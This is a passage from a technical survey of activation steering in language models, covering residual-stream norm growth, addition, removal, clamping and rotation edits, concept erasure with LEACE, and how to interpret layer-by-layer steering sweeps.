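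These vectors were unusually large. In the two settings examined most closely, they were 77 and 26 times as long as the change that a correct prompt normally made at that layer. The Llama vector had a length of about 20, probably longer than the residual stream vector itself at layer 8, judging by Gupta and Shenk's norms for the same model. When scaled down to the size of that normal change, both vectors had less than 2% of the effect of copying in the correct prompt's activations at every later layer.

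Copying in the correct activation at just one layer did no better. The copy changed only the last token's activation, while the earlier tokens still carried scrambled examples of the task. Later attention sublayers could keep bringing in that misleading information and make a small edit fade, even if the model had no mechanism for undoing edits.

### Telling the explanations apart

In active correction, later sublayers respond to the edit by writing in the opposite direction, much as a model sometimes compensates for a removed component. In reinforcement, later sublayers add more of the vector or something else that has the same effect.

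To distinguish removal or amplification by later layers from dilution, one can run the same text with and without the edit, subtract one stream from the other at each later layer, and measure the component of the difference along v in raw units. Suppose this component starts at 5 while the stream's norm grows from 100 to 150. If it is still 5, its share of the norm has fallen from 5% to 3.3% through dilution alone. If it has fallen to 1, later sublayers have removed most of it, and if it has risen to 10, they have added to it. Adding and then subtracting the vector provides a second check.

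| Explanation | Raw component along v at later layers | What should remain after subtracting the added vector later |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | stays the same | almost nothing |
| Active correction | shrinks | a push in the opposite direction |
| Reinforcement along v | grows | part of the intended effect |
| Conversion into other directions | may stay the same | part of the intended effect |

More than one of these effects can occur in the same model. Sinii and colleagues compared the change in the stream for each token with the average change over all tokens. One layer after the edit, the cosine similarity was at least 0.8. It then fell, but never below 0.3, and rose again in the late layers. A similarity of 0.3 means the part specific to each token is about three times as long as the shared part. Since the added vector is identical for every token, the later sublayers must produce this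 variation, and their response can be larger than the vector itself.

By the final layer, edits at any two layers before the last produced average changes with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. Dilution can't explain the late rise in similarity, because the norm of the original stream cancels out of the comparison, so later sublayers must have written something similar for many tokens. Yet the changes had little in common with the vectors trained at the layers they passed through. Later layers seem to convert the edits toward a shared effect on the output rather than reinforce their original direction.

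Claims that later layers correct an added vector often rest on weaker evidence. *MoRFI* (2026) found that the best steering strengths were 1.9 and 2.75 times the displacement that fine-tuning had caused at the same layer. It describes the lack of harm from this overshoot as consistent with self-repair, but leaves a direct measurement to future work. The large strengths could also mean that the steering direction was poorly aligned, since such a direction would need to be added at greater strength.

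A model can also correct for an added vector over the course of a text. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies responses in which the model goes off topic because of steering and then returns. Features associated with self-correction were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in ordinary correct answers. The recovery reduced the effect of steering but did not eliminate it. An edit can therefore last through every layer and still have little effect on the finished answer.

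### Steering at several layers

When a researcher adds vectors at several layers, they all go into the same running sum. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes its three-layer emotion steering this way. Three vectors of length 10 that point in the same direction add up to a vector of length 30, not counting any changes they cause in the outputs of the sublayers between them.

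Scaling each addition to the stream's norm doesn't prevent this accumulation. Suppose the norm grows by 5% per layer, and at each of eight layers a researcher adds a vector in the same direction with 5% of the unedited stream's norm at that layer. The earlier additions shrink relative to the stream, but after the eighth the total is still about 34% of the unedited norm. If the goal were only to offset dilution, the later additions could be much smaller. After an addition of 5 to a stream of norm 100, the norm at the next layer is 105, and adding only 0.25 restores the 5% share. An edit that works only with full additions at all eight layers therefore needs much more than the amount that offsets dilution.

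Adding difference-in-means vectors at two layers can apply the same difference twice. If two classes of text already differ at layer 10, the skip path carries that difference to layer 12, so the vector measured at layer 12 includes it. To imitate the natural difference, the second edit should add only what is still missing after the first. One can measure this by recomputing the class difference with the first edit in place.

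*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), which steers emotion in a speech model, reduces the dose with depth. Its code multiplies each layer's median norm by

0.30 × (1 − layer/31)

This gives about 20% of the norm at layer 10 and 11% at layer 20. The decline limits the build-up, but these figures cover only what is newly added at each layer, not the total already in the stream.

Established steering methods can degrade the output when applied at too many layers, so *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods at a single layer. But Sinii and colleagues trained vectors for all layers together, and under ordinary sampling these beat every single-layer vector. Joint training can adjust each vector's strength to the others, which doesn't happen when vectors are computed separately.

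Each token has its own residual stream, so edits repeated at every generated token don't add up in a single sum. They influence later tokens through attention. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, an edit at one token had little effect on the model's internal state at the next, so continuous steering required a new edit at each token.

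## What adding, removing, clamping and rotating each change

Removing a direction takes away the same fraction of the stream at any norm, so it avoids the scale problem that norm growth creates for adding a fixed vector. Removal can still go wrong for other reasons, and it tests something different from addition.

### The algebra of the four edits

Let s be a direction of length 1, r the norm of an activation h, and c the cosine of the angle between them. The activation splits into a part along s and a part at right angles to it:

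h = cr · s + r√(1 − c²) · u

Here u is another unit vector, orthogonal to s. Addition, removal and clamping don't change the part along u. Rotation changes the parts along both s and u so that the norm stays at r.

| Edit | New component along s | New norm | Length of the change relative to r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition of αs | cr + α | √(r² + 2cαr + α²) | ∣α∣/r |
| Removal | 0 | r√(1 − c²) | ∣c∣ |
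| Clamping to k | k | √(k² + r²(1 − c²)) | ∣k/r − c∣ |
| Rotation by an angle φ | r times the new cosine | r | 2 sin(φ/2) |

The next table applies these formulas to c = 0.2 at norms of 100 and 488, matching the growth in GPT-2 XL between layers 5 and 41. The component along s is 20 at the smaller norm and 97.6 at the larger one.

| Edit | r = 100 | r = 488 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 20 | 20% change, turns 10.7° toward s, norm 105.8 | 4.1% change, turns 2.3° toward s, norm 492.4 |
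| Remove s | 20% change, turns 11.5° away, norm 98.0 | 20% change, turns 11.5° away, norm 478.1 |
| Clamp to 40 | 20% change, turns 10.7° toward s, norm 105.8 | 11.8% change, turns 6.8° away, norm 479.8 |
| Rotate to a cosine of 0.4 | 21% change, turns 12.0° toward s, norm 100 | 21% change, turns 12.0° toward s, norm 488 |

Clamping a component to a fixed value can strengthen a concept in an early layer but weaken it in a late one. For example, clamping to 40 doubles the component in the shorter stream but cuts it by more than half in the longer one.

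Removal changes both streams by the same proportion only because c is 0.2 in both. If c were 0.05 at the later layer, removal would change the stream there by 5%. The difference would arise because a smaller share of the stream points along s, not because of the stream's scale.

### Angular Steering

A pre-norm sublayer receives only the stream's direction, so adding a steering vector s to an activation h, or removing h's component along s, affects that sublayer as if h had been rotated in the plane containing h and s. Vu and Nguyen derive this result and base their method, Angular Steering, on it. Addition always turns h by less than 180° and removal always leaves it at 90° to s, while Angular Steering can rotate it to any angle.

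The method uses one plane for the whole model. Vu and Nguyen compute a difference-in-means vector after each normalisation layer and keep the one most similar to the rest as the first axis, b₁. The second axis, b₂, is the direction along which these vectors vary most, minus any overlap with b₁. If p is the part of an activation that lies in this plane, the edit replaces p with a vector of the same length at a chosen angle θ:

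h′ = h − p + ‖p‖(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

An adaptive version edits only activations that already have a positive component along b₁.

Vu and Nguyen edit the normalised copy of the stream before every sublayer, so the stream's growth doesn't affect the edit. But the same θ can still produce edits of different strength, because the new cosine with b₁ is (‖p‖/‖h‖) cos θ. At θ = 0, the cosine is 0.3 if p is 30% as long as h and 0.1 if p is 10% as long.

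They tested the method on two pairs of emotions, rotating activations in steps of 10° and scoring the resulting text with another language model. The happiness score was low at 0°, rose gradually until 140°, and fell between 290° and 310°. Angles of 70° and 290° give the same component along b₁, but the score was still rising at 70° and had not yet fallen at 290°. The second axis therefore seems to affect emotion too, so θ alone is not a pure measure of how happy the text will be.

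### When zero is not neutral

Removing the component along s sets it to zero, which is neutral only if neutral texts have a component near zero. Tigges and colleagues found that neutral words lie in the middle of the sentiment direction in GPT-2 small, but the middle need not be at zero. Suppose that at some layer cheerful texts have an average component of 60 and gloomy texts 40. A neutral text would have about 50, so setting the component to zero would make every text look far gloomier than the average gloomy text did before.

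Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a formula for the size of this mistake. They take pairs of texts from opposite classes and define the dose of a clamp to k as

λ = 2(m − k)/Δ

where m is the midpoint of the pair's two values, and Δ is the other text's value minus this text's value. A dose of 1 leaves the text unchanged, 0 makes it neutral, and −1 gives it the opposite text's value. In the example, setting the component to zero gives the cheerful text a dose of −5. The gloomy text gets a dose of +5, so removal leaves it five times as far from neutral as before, on the same side.

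The usual repair is to remove only the deviation from the mean activation μ at that layer:

h′ = h − ((h − μ) · s) s

This is the same as clamping to μ · s. With equal numbers of cheerful and gloomy texts, it moves both classes' averages to 50. If the norm, the components and the mean all grow fivefold by a later layer, the change also grows fivefold and stays the same size relative to the norm. But the researcher has to measure the mean again at each layer, because a value of 50 would be wrong where the classes average 300 and 200.

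Clamping to the mean is neutral only on average. Ahmad and colleagues applied the formula to individual neurons in four language models that judged statements true or false, and found that clamping to the mean gave different pairs of texts different doses. For example, if a pair has values of 53 and 51, the midpoint is 52. Clamping the first text to 50 puts it 2 below the midpoint, twice as far below as its opposite, so the dose is −2.

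The mean is not always the least harmful constant either. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero did less damage than setting them to their mean in image-recognition networks. In transformers, however, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that setting whole attention heads and MLPs to zero was too aggressive. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead searches for the constant that gives the lowest loss, on the reasoning that a bad constant removes information and can also give later layers false information.

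### Concept erasure

Concept erasure aims to remove a concept from activations with as little other damage as possible. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Equal means are sufficient because, with the usual convex loss functions, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If all the means coincide, the classifier's output is the same at each mean, and always guessing that output does at least as well as the classifier.

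For two classes whose means differ by a vector δ, an eraser must therefore remove δ. Plain removal along δ does this, and adding the mean back doesn't undo it, since both classes shift equally. The LEACE method (least-squares concept erasure) finds the eraser that also changes the activations least on average. For two classes, its formula reduces to

h′ = h − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The inverse Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that plain removal is equivalent to LEACE when the mean is zero and the coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance of 1. Residual streams with massive activations are far from meeting these conditions.

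A two-coordinate example shows what can happen when a massive coordinate dominates s. Let the overall mean be (300, 37) and the difference between the classes (4, 3). Within each class, the coordinates vary independently, with standard deviations of 20 and 5. The edits change an activation of (320, 40) as follows.

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain removal | (96, −128) |
| Removal to the mean | (305.8, 29.3) |
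| LEACE | (314.4, 35.8) |

Plain removal halves the norm and reverses the sign of the second coordinate, even though the class means are only 5 units apart. Restoring the mean prevents most of this damage, and LEACE reduces it further. If each class mean comes from 50 examples, the difference of 4 in the massive coordinate equals one standard error, so it could easily be noise.

*LEACE* also compares erasers in language models by erasing part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the input to every layer. The paper's own method raised the loss of LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An older method, which neither restores the mean nor adjusts for correlations, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than guessing from word frequencies alone. Erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The older method would have made part of speech seem about two and a half times as important. The comparison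 doesn't show which of the two corrections made the difference.

LEACE can also erase information about language. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) applied it to document embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole document, and the separate clusters merged into one. Removing the direction of greatest variance instead gave less consistent gains and lowered scores on a general benchmark more.

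Making the class means equal doesn't remove all information about the class. Suppose one class always scores 0 along some direction, while the other scores 1 two-thirds of the time and −2 otherwise. Both classes average zero, yet the second scores higher two times out of three. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about rankings, and the non-linear MLPs in later layers could also use such a pattern. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) tries to match the classes' whole distributions, but applies LEACE first because its matching step doesn't guarantee equal means. *MANCE* (2026) can be added to any eraser and keeps the edited activations close to ones the model naturally produces.

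### Wrong directions and rewritten components

Removing a direction also shortens every direction that overlaps with it. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives the fraction of length that remains as √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine between the two directions. At ρ = 0.6, the other direction keeps 80% of its length. A different linear edit can preserve its full length, but has to amplify part of the activation by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.25 at ρ = 0.6 and 3.2 at ρ = 0.95. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) uses such an edit to erase a concept while keeping the linear relationship between the activations and a chosen task.

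The same formula shows how much of a concept survives when the estimated direction is wrong. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) studies when Llama 3.3 70B asks a clarifying question instead of answering. Difference-in-means directions from two halves of the data had a cosine of 0.82. If the errors in the two halves are independent and equally large, each estimate has a cosine of about 0.91 with the true direction. Removing either estimate would then leave 42% of the length of a vector along the true direction. A direction can predict a behaviour well and still be a poor one to remove. Ridge regression gave a direction that predicted the behaviour about equally well, but the estimates from the two halves had a cosine of only 0.29, which by the same reasoning would leave 84% of the length.

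Later layers can also write the removed component back. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When the researchers withheld a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer's output could point in the same direction as the missing contribution, especially early in the model. They also estimated each layer's response to small changes in its input. Where correction occurred, many of the strongest directions in the previous layer's output had a response close to −1, which means the layer cancels the change. If s is such a direction, the next layer restores most of what a small removal took away. Other directions had a response of about +0.5, so the next layer would remove more of the component.

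One remedy is to remove the direction at every layer. *LEACE* does this one layer at a time, estimating an eraser and applying it before computing the next layer's activations. If all the erasers are estimated from the unedited model, they may fail, because each edit changes the activations in later layers.

Removing a component can make its contribution look smaller than it is, even when nothing later writes the component back. Ahmad and colleagues found that 52 of the 81 later neurons and other small units they examined counteracted the true-or-false signal in proportion to its strength. Removing the signal also removes this counteraction, so the output changes by less than the signal's own contribution. Removal also shortens the residual stream vector, so normalisation scales up everything that remains, but this explained at most 4.5% of the change they checked.

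### Needed or sufficient

Removal tests whether a behaviour depends on a component, and addition tests whether the component is enough to produce it. A component can pass only one of these tests. For example, if a model has two separate signals for sentiment and either is enough, adding one changes the output but removing one does not. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) therefore removes a main circuit first, to find the backups that matter only without it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) makes the same distinction for activations copied between texts. Copying from a text with the behaviour into one without it tests sufficiency, and copying the other way tests necessity.

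The clarifying-question direction passed both the addition and removal tests. The median norm at layer 40 of Llama 3.3 70B was 12.1, and adding a vector of length 12 there raised the rate of clarifying questions from 40% to 86%. Removing the direction at all 80 layers cut the rate from 42% to 18% on one half of the prompts and from 46% to 10% on the other. Subtracting the same length-12 vector at layer 40 alone cut it to zero. But subtraction can push the component well past its neutral value, so this larger effect doesn't make it a stronger test of whether the behavior depends on the direction.

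*Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026) examines a network that generates data about pairs of particles called muons. One direction could steer the network's output but was not needed to produce it. Its steering effect was about half as strong as that of the study's main direction, and removing it left the output unchanged. The study restored the mean when removing the direction, so a badly chosen neutral value is unlikely to explain the lack of change.

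*Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026) reports the opposite pattern for sentiment. Removing a sentiment direction lowered classification accuracy by 5.5 points in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B. Adding the direction steered Llama and Mistral models but not Qwen or Gemma models, though this doesn't establish that Qwen can't be steered with it. The accuracy drops don't show that Qwen itself needs the direction either, because they were measured with a separate classifier trained on unedited activations. Radwan also set the component to zero without restoring the mean, which could push nearly every review to the same side of the classifier's threshold. Accuracy would then be about 50%, close to the 50.5% that Qwen3-8B scored.

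Norm differences could explain the failed steering, since Gupta and Shenk report much larger norms for Qwen3 models and Gemma 2 2B than for Llama-3.1-8B. If Radwan used the same coefficients throughout, the edits were small relative to the residual stream in the two families that didn't respond. The remedy would be to increase the coefficient, since replacing the addition with a removal wouldn't test whether the direction can steer.

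### Choosing an edit

| Question | Example | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Can this direction produce the behaviour? | Does it make replies more cheerful? | Add it at several fractions of the norm |
| Does the model need what varies along it? | Does the model use this direction to identify the language of a text? | Remove it to each layer's mean, at every layer if later ones restore it |
| What would the model do if only this component were different? | Would it call a true statement false? | Clamp it to the value from a matched false statement |
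| How does behaviour depend on direction alone? | How does a reply change between sad and happy? | Rotate, and report the plane and the angle |

Each of these tests needs a control, and the usual control for removal is weak. The size of a removal depends on c, the cosine between the direction and the activation, and not on the direction's length. Researchers often remove a random unit direction and describe it as matched in norm, but in a stream with 4,096 coordinates, such a direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with the activation. Removing it therefore changes the stream by about 1.6%, compared with 20% for a direction with c = 0.2. A fairer control is to subtract a random vector with the same length as the component the real edit removes.

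## Whether an edit should keep the norm fixed

Rotation turns an activation through the same angle however long the stream has grown, which is a good reason to use it across layers. Some researchers go further and argue that an edit should leave each activation's norm exactly as it was. You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, make this case most fully. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

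1. A concept corresponds to the direction of an activation, not to its length.
2. Changing the length does harm, because later layers then receive activations unlike those the model normally produces.
3. An edit should therefore change the direction and keep the length.

Dang and Ngo extend the second premise by saying that changes in norm can build up when a researcher edits several layers, and that these changes make the strength of steering vary unpredictably between layers and prompts.

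Aparin and Gaintseva tested both premises on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used four datasets, one on truthfulness, one on toxic comments and two on review sentiment. In each model, they edited every token's activation at a single layer, 75% of the way through the network.

### Concepts and direction

For the first premise, Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear probes on raw activations, on the same activations rescaled to length 1, and on the norms alone. On one of the sentiment datasets, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 92.5% accuracy with the raw vectors, 92.4% with the rescaled vectors and 53.4% with the norms. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, rescaling changed accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points, and probes trained on the norms alone scored between 45% and 58%, close to guessing.

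The test was easy to pass for most of these models, because the norm of the last prompt token at the edited layer varied by only 6% to 9% of its mean in the Llama and Qwen models, so dividing by it hardly changes the data. Gemma 2 9B is a better test because its norms varied by 53%, and its raw and rescaled probes were also nearly equal. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, You and colleagues report that true and false answers to TruthfulQA had mean norms within 1% of each other at every layer.

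Aparin and Gaintseva attribute Gemma's wide spread to the normalisation of its sublayer outputs. That can't be the whole explanation, since Dalili and colleagues found a spread of only 5% to 13% in Gemma 2 2B, which has the same design. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude in a blog summary of their study, *a geometric account of activation steering through angle*, that activations do not lie close to a sphere. This finding doesn't count against rotation, which keeps each token's own norm and doesn't need tokens to share one.

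A probe can show that a classifier can find a concept in an activation's direction, but this doesn't show that the model ignores the norm. Vardhan and Sai Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, tested this in eight middle layers of Pythia-410M, where norms were typically 15 to 25. They moved every activation by a fixed distance, either by turning it in a random direction or by rescaling it up or down. At a distance of 1, turning raised the loss by 0.368 and rescaling by only 0.009. Guda likewise found that scrambling the direction of a large component of the stream did far more damage than shrinking it.

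Grammar was an exception. At a distance of 5, rescaling cut Pythia's accuracy at matching verbs to their subjects from 89.5% to 69.1%, while turning cut it only to 87.9%. This result needs replication, because turning also raised the loss from 4.1 to 7.9, and it is strange that a model this damaged still chose the right verb so often. Vardhan and Sai Teja also found different patterns in models that use RMSNorm, such as Llama and Qwen. The first premise is therefore well supported for sentiment, toxicity and truthfulness, but less certain for other properties of text.

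### Separating the angle from the norm

Testing the second premise requires edits that reach the same direction with different norms. Let r be the norm of the activation, c its starting cosine with the unit steering vector s, and γ the cosine that the researcher wants. Aparin and Gaintseva derive the coefficient that reaches it:

α = r · (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

Addition leaves the part of the activation at right angles to s unchanged, so the new norm is

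r · √(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²)

For r = 100, c = 0.2 and γ = 0.4, the coefficient is 22.8 and the norm rises by 6.9%, to 106.9. At r = 488, the coefficient is 111 and the norm rises by the same percentage. Addition with this formula therefore accounts for norm growth as well as rotation does.

The study compared six edits.

| Edit | Same for every token | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition | the added vector | changes |
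| Fixed addition, renormalised | the added vector | restored afterwards |
| Matched addition | the final cosine | changes |
| Spherical steering | the final cosine | kept |
| Fixed rotation | the angle turned | kept |
| Spherical steering with norm scaling | the final cosine | multiplied by a chosen factor |

For the three edits that don't set the final cosine, Aparin and Gaintseva chose the strength that gave the target cosine on average, but the cosine still varied widely between tokens.

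Matched addition and spherical steering give an activation the same direction and differ only in its length. They performed similarly at low targets, but at high targets spherical steering did much more damage to the model's predictions of ordinary text and to its MMLU accuracy, even though it kept the norm fixed.

The last edit in the table tests the norm directly. The next table compares keeping the norm fixed with raising it by 20%. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss on ordinary text, so lower is better. The table gives it as a multiple of the unsteered model's value. The steering effect is the average change in the behaviour score, in percentage points.

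| Target cosine | Perplexity, norm kept | Perplexity, norm +20% | Steering effect, norm kept | Steering effect, norm +20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10× | 1.12× | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71× | 1.69× | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98× | 6.21× | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8× | 83.5× | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At a target of 0.7, the longer activations improved perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 with little change in the steering effect. Of the four norms tested, from 10% below the original to 20% above it, the largest gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 comparisons. These results contradict at least the strict form of the second premise.

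But in practice this is a weak reason to lengthen activations. A model whose perplexity has risen 84-fold is about as useless as one whose perplexity has risen 152-fold, and both steered less effectively than at a target of 0.3. At 0.3, the extra norm lowered average perplexity by about 1%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama gained more, and its perplexity ratio fell from 1.96 to 1.78. Matched addition and rotation are nearly the same edit at this strength, since addition lengthens an activation that starts at right angles to s by only 5%.

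According to the paper, renormalising after fixed addition changed little, but in the blog summary Aparin and Gaintseva write that it made the text worse. If the change in norm were what makes addition harmful, renormalising should have helped, and by both accounts it didn't. Keeping the norm also didn't guarantee good text, since fixed rotation, which also keeps the norm, gave much higher perplexity at high targets than renormalised addition did.

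The first token may account for part of that last difference. Its norm can be many times the usual size, so adding a fixed vector barely changes its direction, while a fixed rotation turns it by the same angle as any other token. If this explanation is right, fixed rotation did more damage partly because it disturbed an attention sink that addition barely changed.

### How the norm can matter despite normalisation

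In a pre-norm model, rescaling an edited activation to its original norm can't change the next sublayer's input, because normalisation is scale-invariant. The rescaling first has an effect when the model adds the sublayer's update to the stream, because it changes the size of the stream relative to that update.

Suppose two edited activations point in the same direction but have norms of 100 and 120, and the next sublayer adds an update of length 30 at right angles to both. The shorter one turns by about 17° and the longer one by about 14°, so they now point in different directions and later sublayers receive different inputs. Racioppo (2026), in *The Transformer as a Polar State Estimator*, uses the same geometry to treat a vector's length as a measure of confidence, since noise of a fixed size changes a longer vector's direction less.

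In Vardhan and Sai Teja's measurements, such a difference grew. At the last layer where they rescaled activations, the edited stream was 12.7 away from the original. Eight layers later, with no further edits, the distance was 38.9.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the norm limits how much information an activation can hold. When the norm is fixed, a strong edit uses much of it for one concept and leaves less for the context, and increasing the norm makes room again. Vector arithmetic gives a simpler explanation. Rotating an activation from a right angle with the concept direction to a cosine of 0.7 shrinks the rest of the activation to 71% of its original length. Also increasing the norm by 20% brings this to 86%, while an addition that reaches the same cosine keeps it at 100% and raises the norm by 40%. The next sublayer receives the same mixture in all three cases, but later updates are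 then added to the stream, and their length doesn't depend on the stream's. Sublayers compute those updates from heavily distorted inputs, and the updates disturb the context less when the stream is longer.

The experiments don't distinguish between these accounts, and neither explains all the results. Both imply that renormalising should also do noticeable damage after a strong fixed addition, but the paper reports little difference there, and it's not clear why.

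### Truthfulness and detoxification

You et al. report better results for rotation than for addition. Their method computes a truthful direction as the difference in mean activations between true and false answers, then rotates activations a fraction of the way toward it. A gate increases this fraction for activations that point toward falsehood and leaves unchanged those that already point toward truth. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, the method raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 38.2% to 53.2%, while contrastive activation addition raised it to 40.5%.

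Dalili and colleagues later tested the same two methods on four other models. The scores below are for open-ended TruthfulQA answers and combine truthfulness with informativeness, so that a model can't score well by declining to answer.

| Model | Study | Unsteered | Addition | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | You and colleagues | 48.2% | 49.7% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | You and colleagues | 74.4% | 68.0% | 77.8% |
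| Llama-3.1-8B | Dalili and colleagues | 43.0% | 61.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Dalili and colleagues | 64.8% | 67.7% | 61.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Dalili and colleagues | 36.9% | 63.2% | 60.8% |
| Falcon-7B | Dalili and colleagues | 29.1% | 37.9% | 37.7% |

Rotation clearly outperformed addition in the original study, but in the rerun it did better on only one of the four models and did worse than addition on Qwen. In the detoxification tests, rotation produced less toxic text than addition on Mistral and Llama, but more toxic text on Falcon and Qwen. On Qwen it also raised perplexity to 68, compared with 28 for addition.

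Even a consistent win would be weak evidence about the effect of the norm, because the two methods also differ in the gate and in how far they turn each token. You et al. came closer to a fair comparison by switching the gate off, varying the strength of both methods, and comparing settings that reduced the activations' effective rank (roughly the number of independent directions they occupy) by the same amount. Rotation scored 8 to 10 points higher on the multiple-choice questions. But equal loss of rank doesn't imply equal angles, so this comparison still doesn't isolate the norm. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) also reports that rotation defended better against harmful prompts than a matched addition. If the two were matched by step length, the addition would have turned the activations slightly less.

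Keeping the norm exactly fixed doesn't prevent damage. When You et al. rotated activations in layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B at the highest strength setting, 97% of the answers were truthful but only 12% were informative. The combined score fell to 11%, compared with 36% without steering and 54% at half that setting.

Dalili and colleagues' method, COBRAS, also restores the original norm. It moves each activation over the sphere in small steps, toward nearby examples of the desired behaviour and away from examples of the undesired one. It had the best combined score on all four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, adapting the edit to each activation mattered much more than the geometry. Replacing the spherical geometry with straight-line geometry lowered the score only from 63.6% to 61.5%, with a standard deviation of about one point across runs. Removing the rule that weakens steering for well-aligned activations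 lowered it to 34.3%, or to 50.4% with the average step size held constant.

COBRAS also has a gate that weakens steering on prompts unlike its training examples. Without the gate, accuracy on GSM8K maths problems fell from 49.5% to 0.6%, even though every edit still kept the norm fixed.

Dang and Ngo's Selective Steering provides weaker evidence than it appears to. They argue that the Angular Steering formula distorts norms and that their own rotation fixes this. But that formula preserves the length of the component in the steering plane and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged, so by Pythagoras's theorem the total norm stays the same. Their criticism could hold only if the software departs from the formula.

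Selective Steering produced more stable text than Angular Steering. Dang and Ngo tested eight models at every angle in steps of 10°. Perplexity never crossed their threshold for unstable text with Selective Steering, but it often did with Angular Steering, especially in small models. Two differences other than norm preservation are more likely to be the cause. Selective Steering turns each activation by the same angle instead of moving them all to the same angle, and it edits only layers where the two classes' average components along the steering direction have opposite signs.

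### The untested layers

In all of these studies, an activation's direction carried the concepts tested, and turning it too far ruined the text whether or not the norm changed. You et al. attribute addition's worse results to the change in norm, while Aparin and Gaintseva's controlled comparisons suggest that the cause is how far each token's activation turns. Aparin and Gaintseva's explanation has better support, because only they varied the norm while holding the direction fixed.

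But it did so at only one depth, 75% of the way through the model, as Aparin and Gaintseva acknowledge, and the calculations suggest that the answer depends on the layer. After the last layer of a pre-norm model, the norm can't matter, because the final normalisation removes it before the model scores the next token. Near the start, updates can be as long as the stream, so a 20% change in norm could noticeably alter how far the next few updates turn the stream. In a model like Llama-3.1-8B, whose norm grows 136-fold, the length added by that change would be a negligible part of the final stream. The effect of the norm could be larger or smaller at other depths, and it need not change steadily with depth.

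Repeating the norm-scaling experiment at several depths would settle this. The most useful cosines to target would be about 0.1 to 0.3, where the steered models still produced usable predictions at the one depth tested.

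## What a steering sweep shows about where a behaviour resides

Researchers often repeat a steering edit at each layer in turn and conclude that the model handles the behaviour at the layer with the largest effect. A claim such as "refusal lives at layer 15" can mean at least four different things.

| Claim about layer 15 | Direct test |
|---|---|
| The behaviour is readable there | Train a probe on that layer's activations and test it on new texts |
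| The model computes it there | Replace the outputs of that layer's sublayers and check whether later activations lose the information |
| Steering works best there | Compare the best result of steering at every layer |
| The model needs it there | Remove the component at that layer and check whether the behaviour disappears |

Suppose a user makes a harmful request, and the MLP in layer 10 writes into the residual stream, at the last word of the request, that it is harmful. An attention head in layer 14 copies this information to the final token of the prompt, where layers 16 to 22 use it to produce a refusal. The model computes harmfulness at layer 10, but a probe on the final token can't detect it before layer 14. Removing it from the final token at layer 15 prevents the refusal, but after layer 16, removing it has less and less effect. Steering the final token might also work best at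 layer 15, although layer 15 computes nothing about harmfulness.

How well a probe can read a concept at a given layer is a poor guide to where a behaviour resides, because the residual stream carries forward what earlier sublayers wrote. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) measured how often a probe ranks an example of a concept above a non-example. From three-eighths of the depth upwards, this fraction varied by at most 0.04 between layers for every model and concept tested.

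### From a peak to a location

The usual inference from a sweep has four premises:

1. The same coefficient is the same dose at every layer.
2. The same dose, relative to the norm, is an equally fair test of every layer.
3. The steering vector is equally well estimated at every layer.
4. Steering works best where the model computes the behaviour.

If all four claims hold, the model computes the behaviour at the layer where the sweep peaks. But norm growth makes the claim about equal coefficients false in most models, and this alone can produce a peak.

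Suppose every layer responds in the same way to relative strength, with the best result at 20% of the norm and worse results on either side. A vector of length 10 then works best at the layer where the norm is 50. Earlier layers receive too much and later ones too little. Doubling the vector's length moves the peak to the layer where the norm is 100. If the norm grows by a factor g per layer, the peak moves by

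log 2 / log g

layers. That is about 16 layers at GPT-2 XL's growth rate of 4.5%, and between four and five at Llama-3.1-8B's average of 17%.

An easy check on a published sweep is to rerun it with twice the coefficient. If the peak moves to a later layer, the vector's strength relative to the residual stream probably explains at least part of the peak's original position. The check is less informative for unnormalised difference-in-means vectors, because their norms also grow with depth and their relative strength may hardly change across layers.

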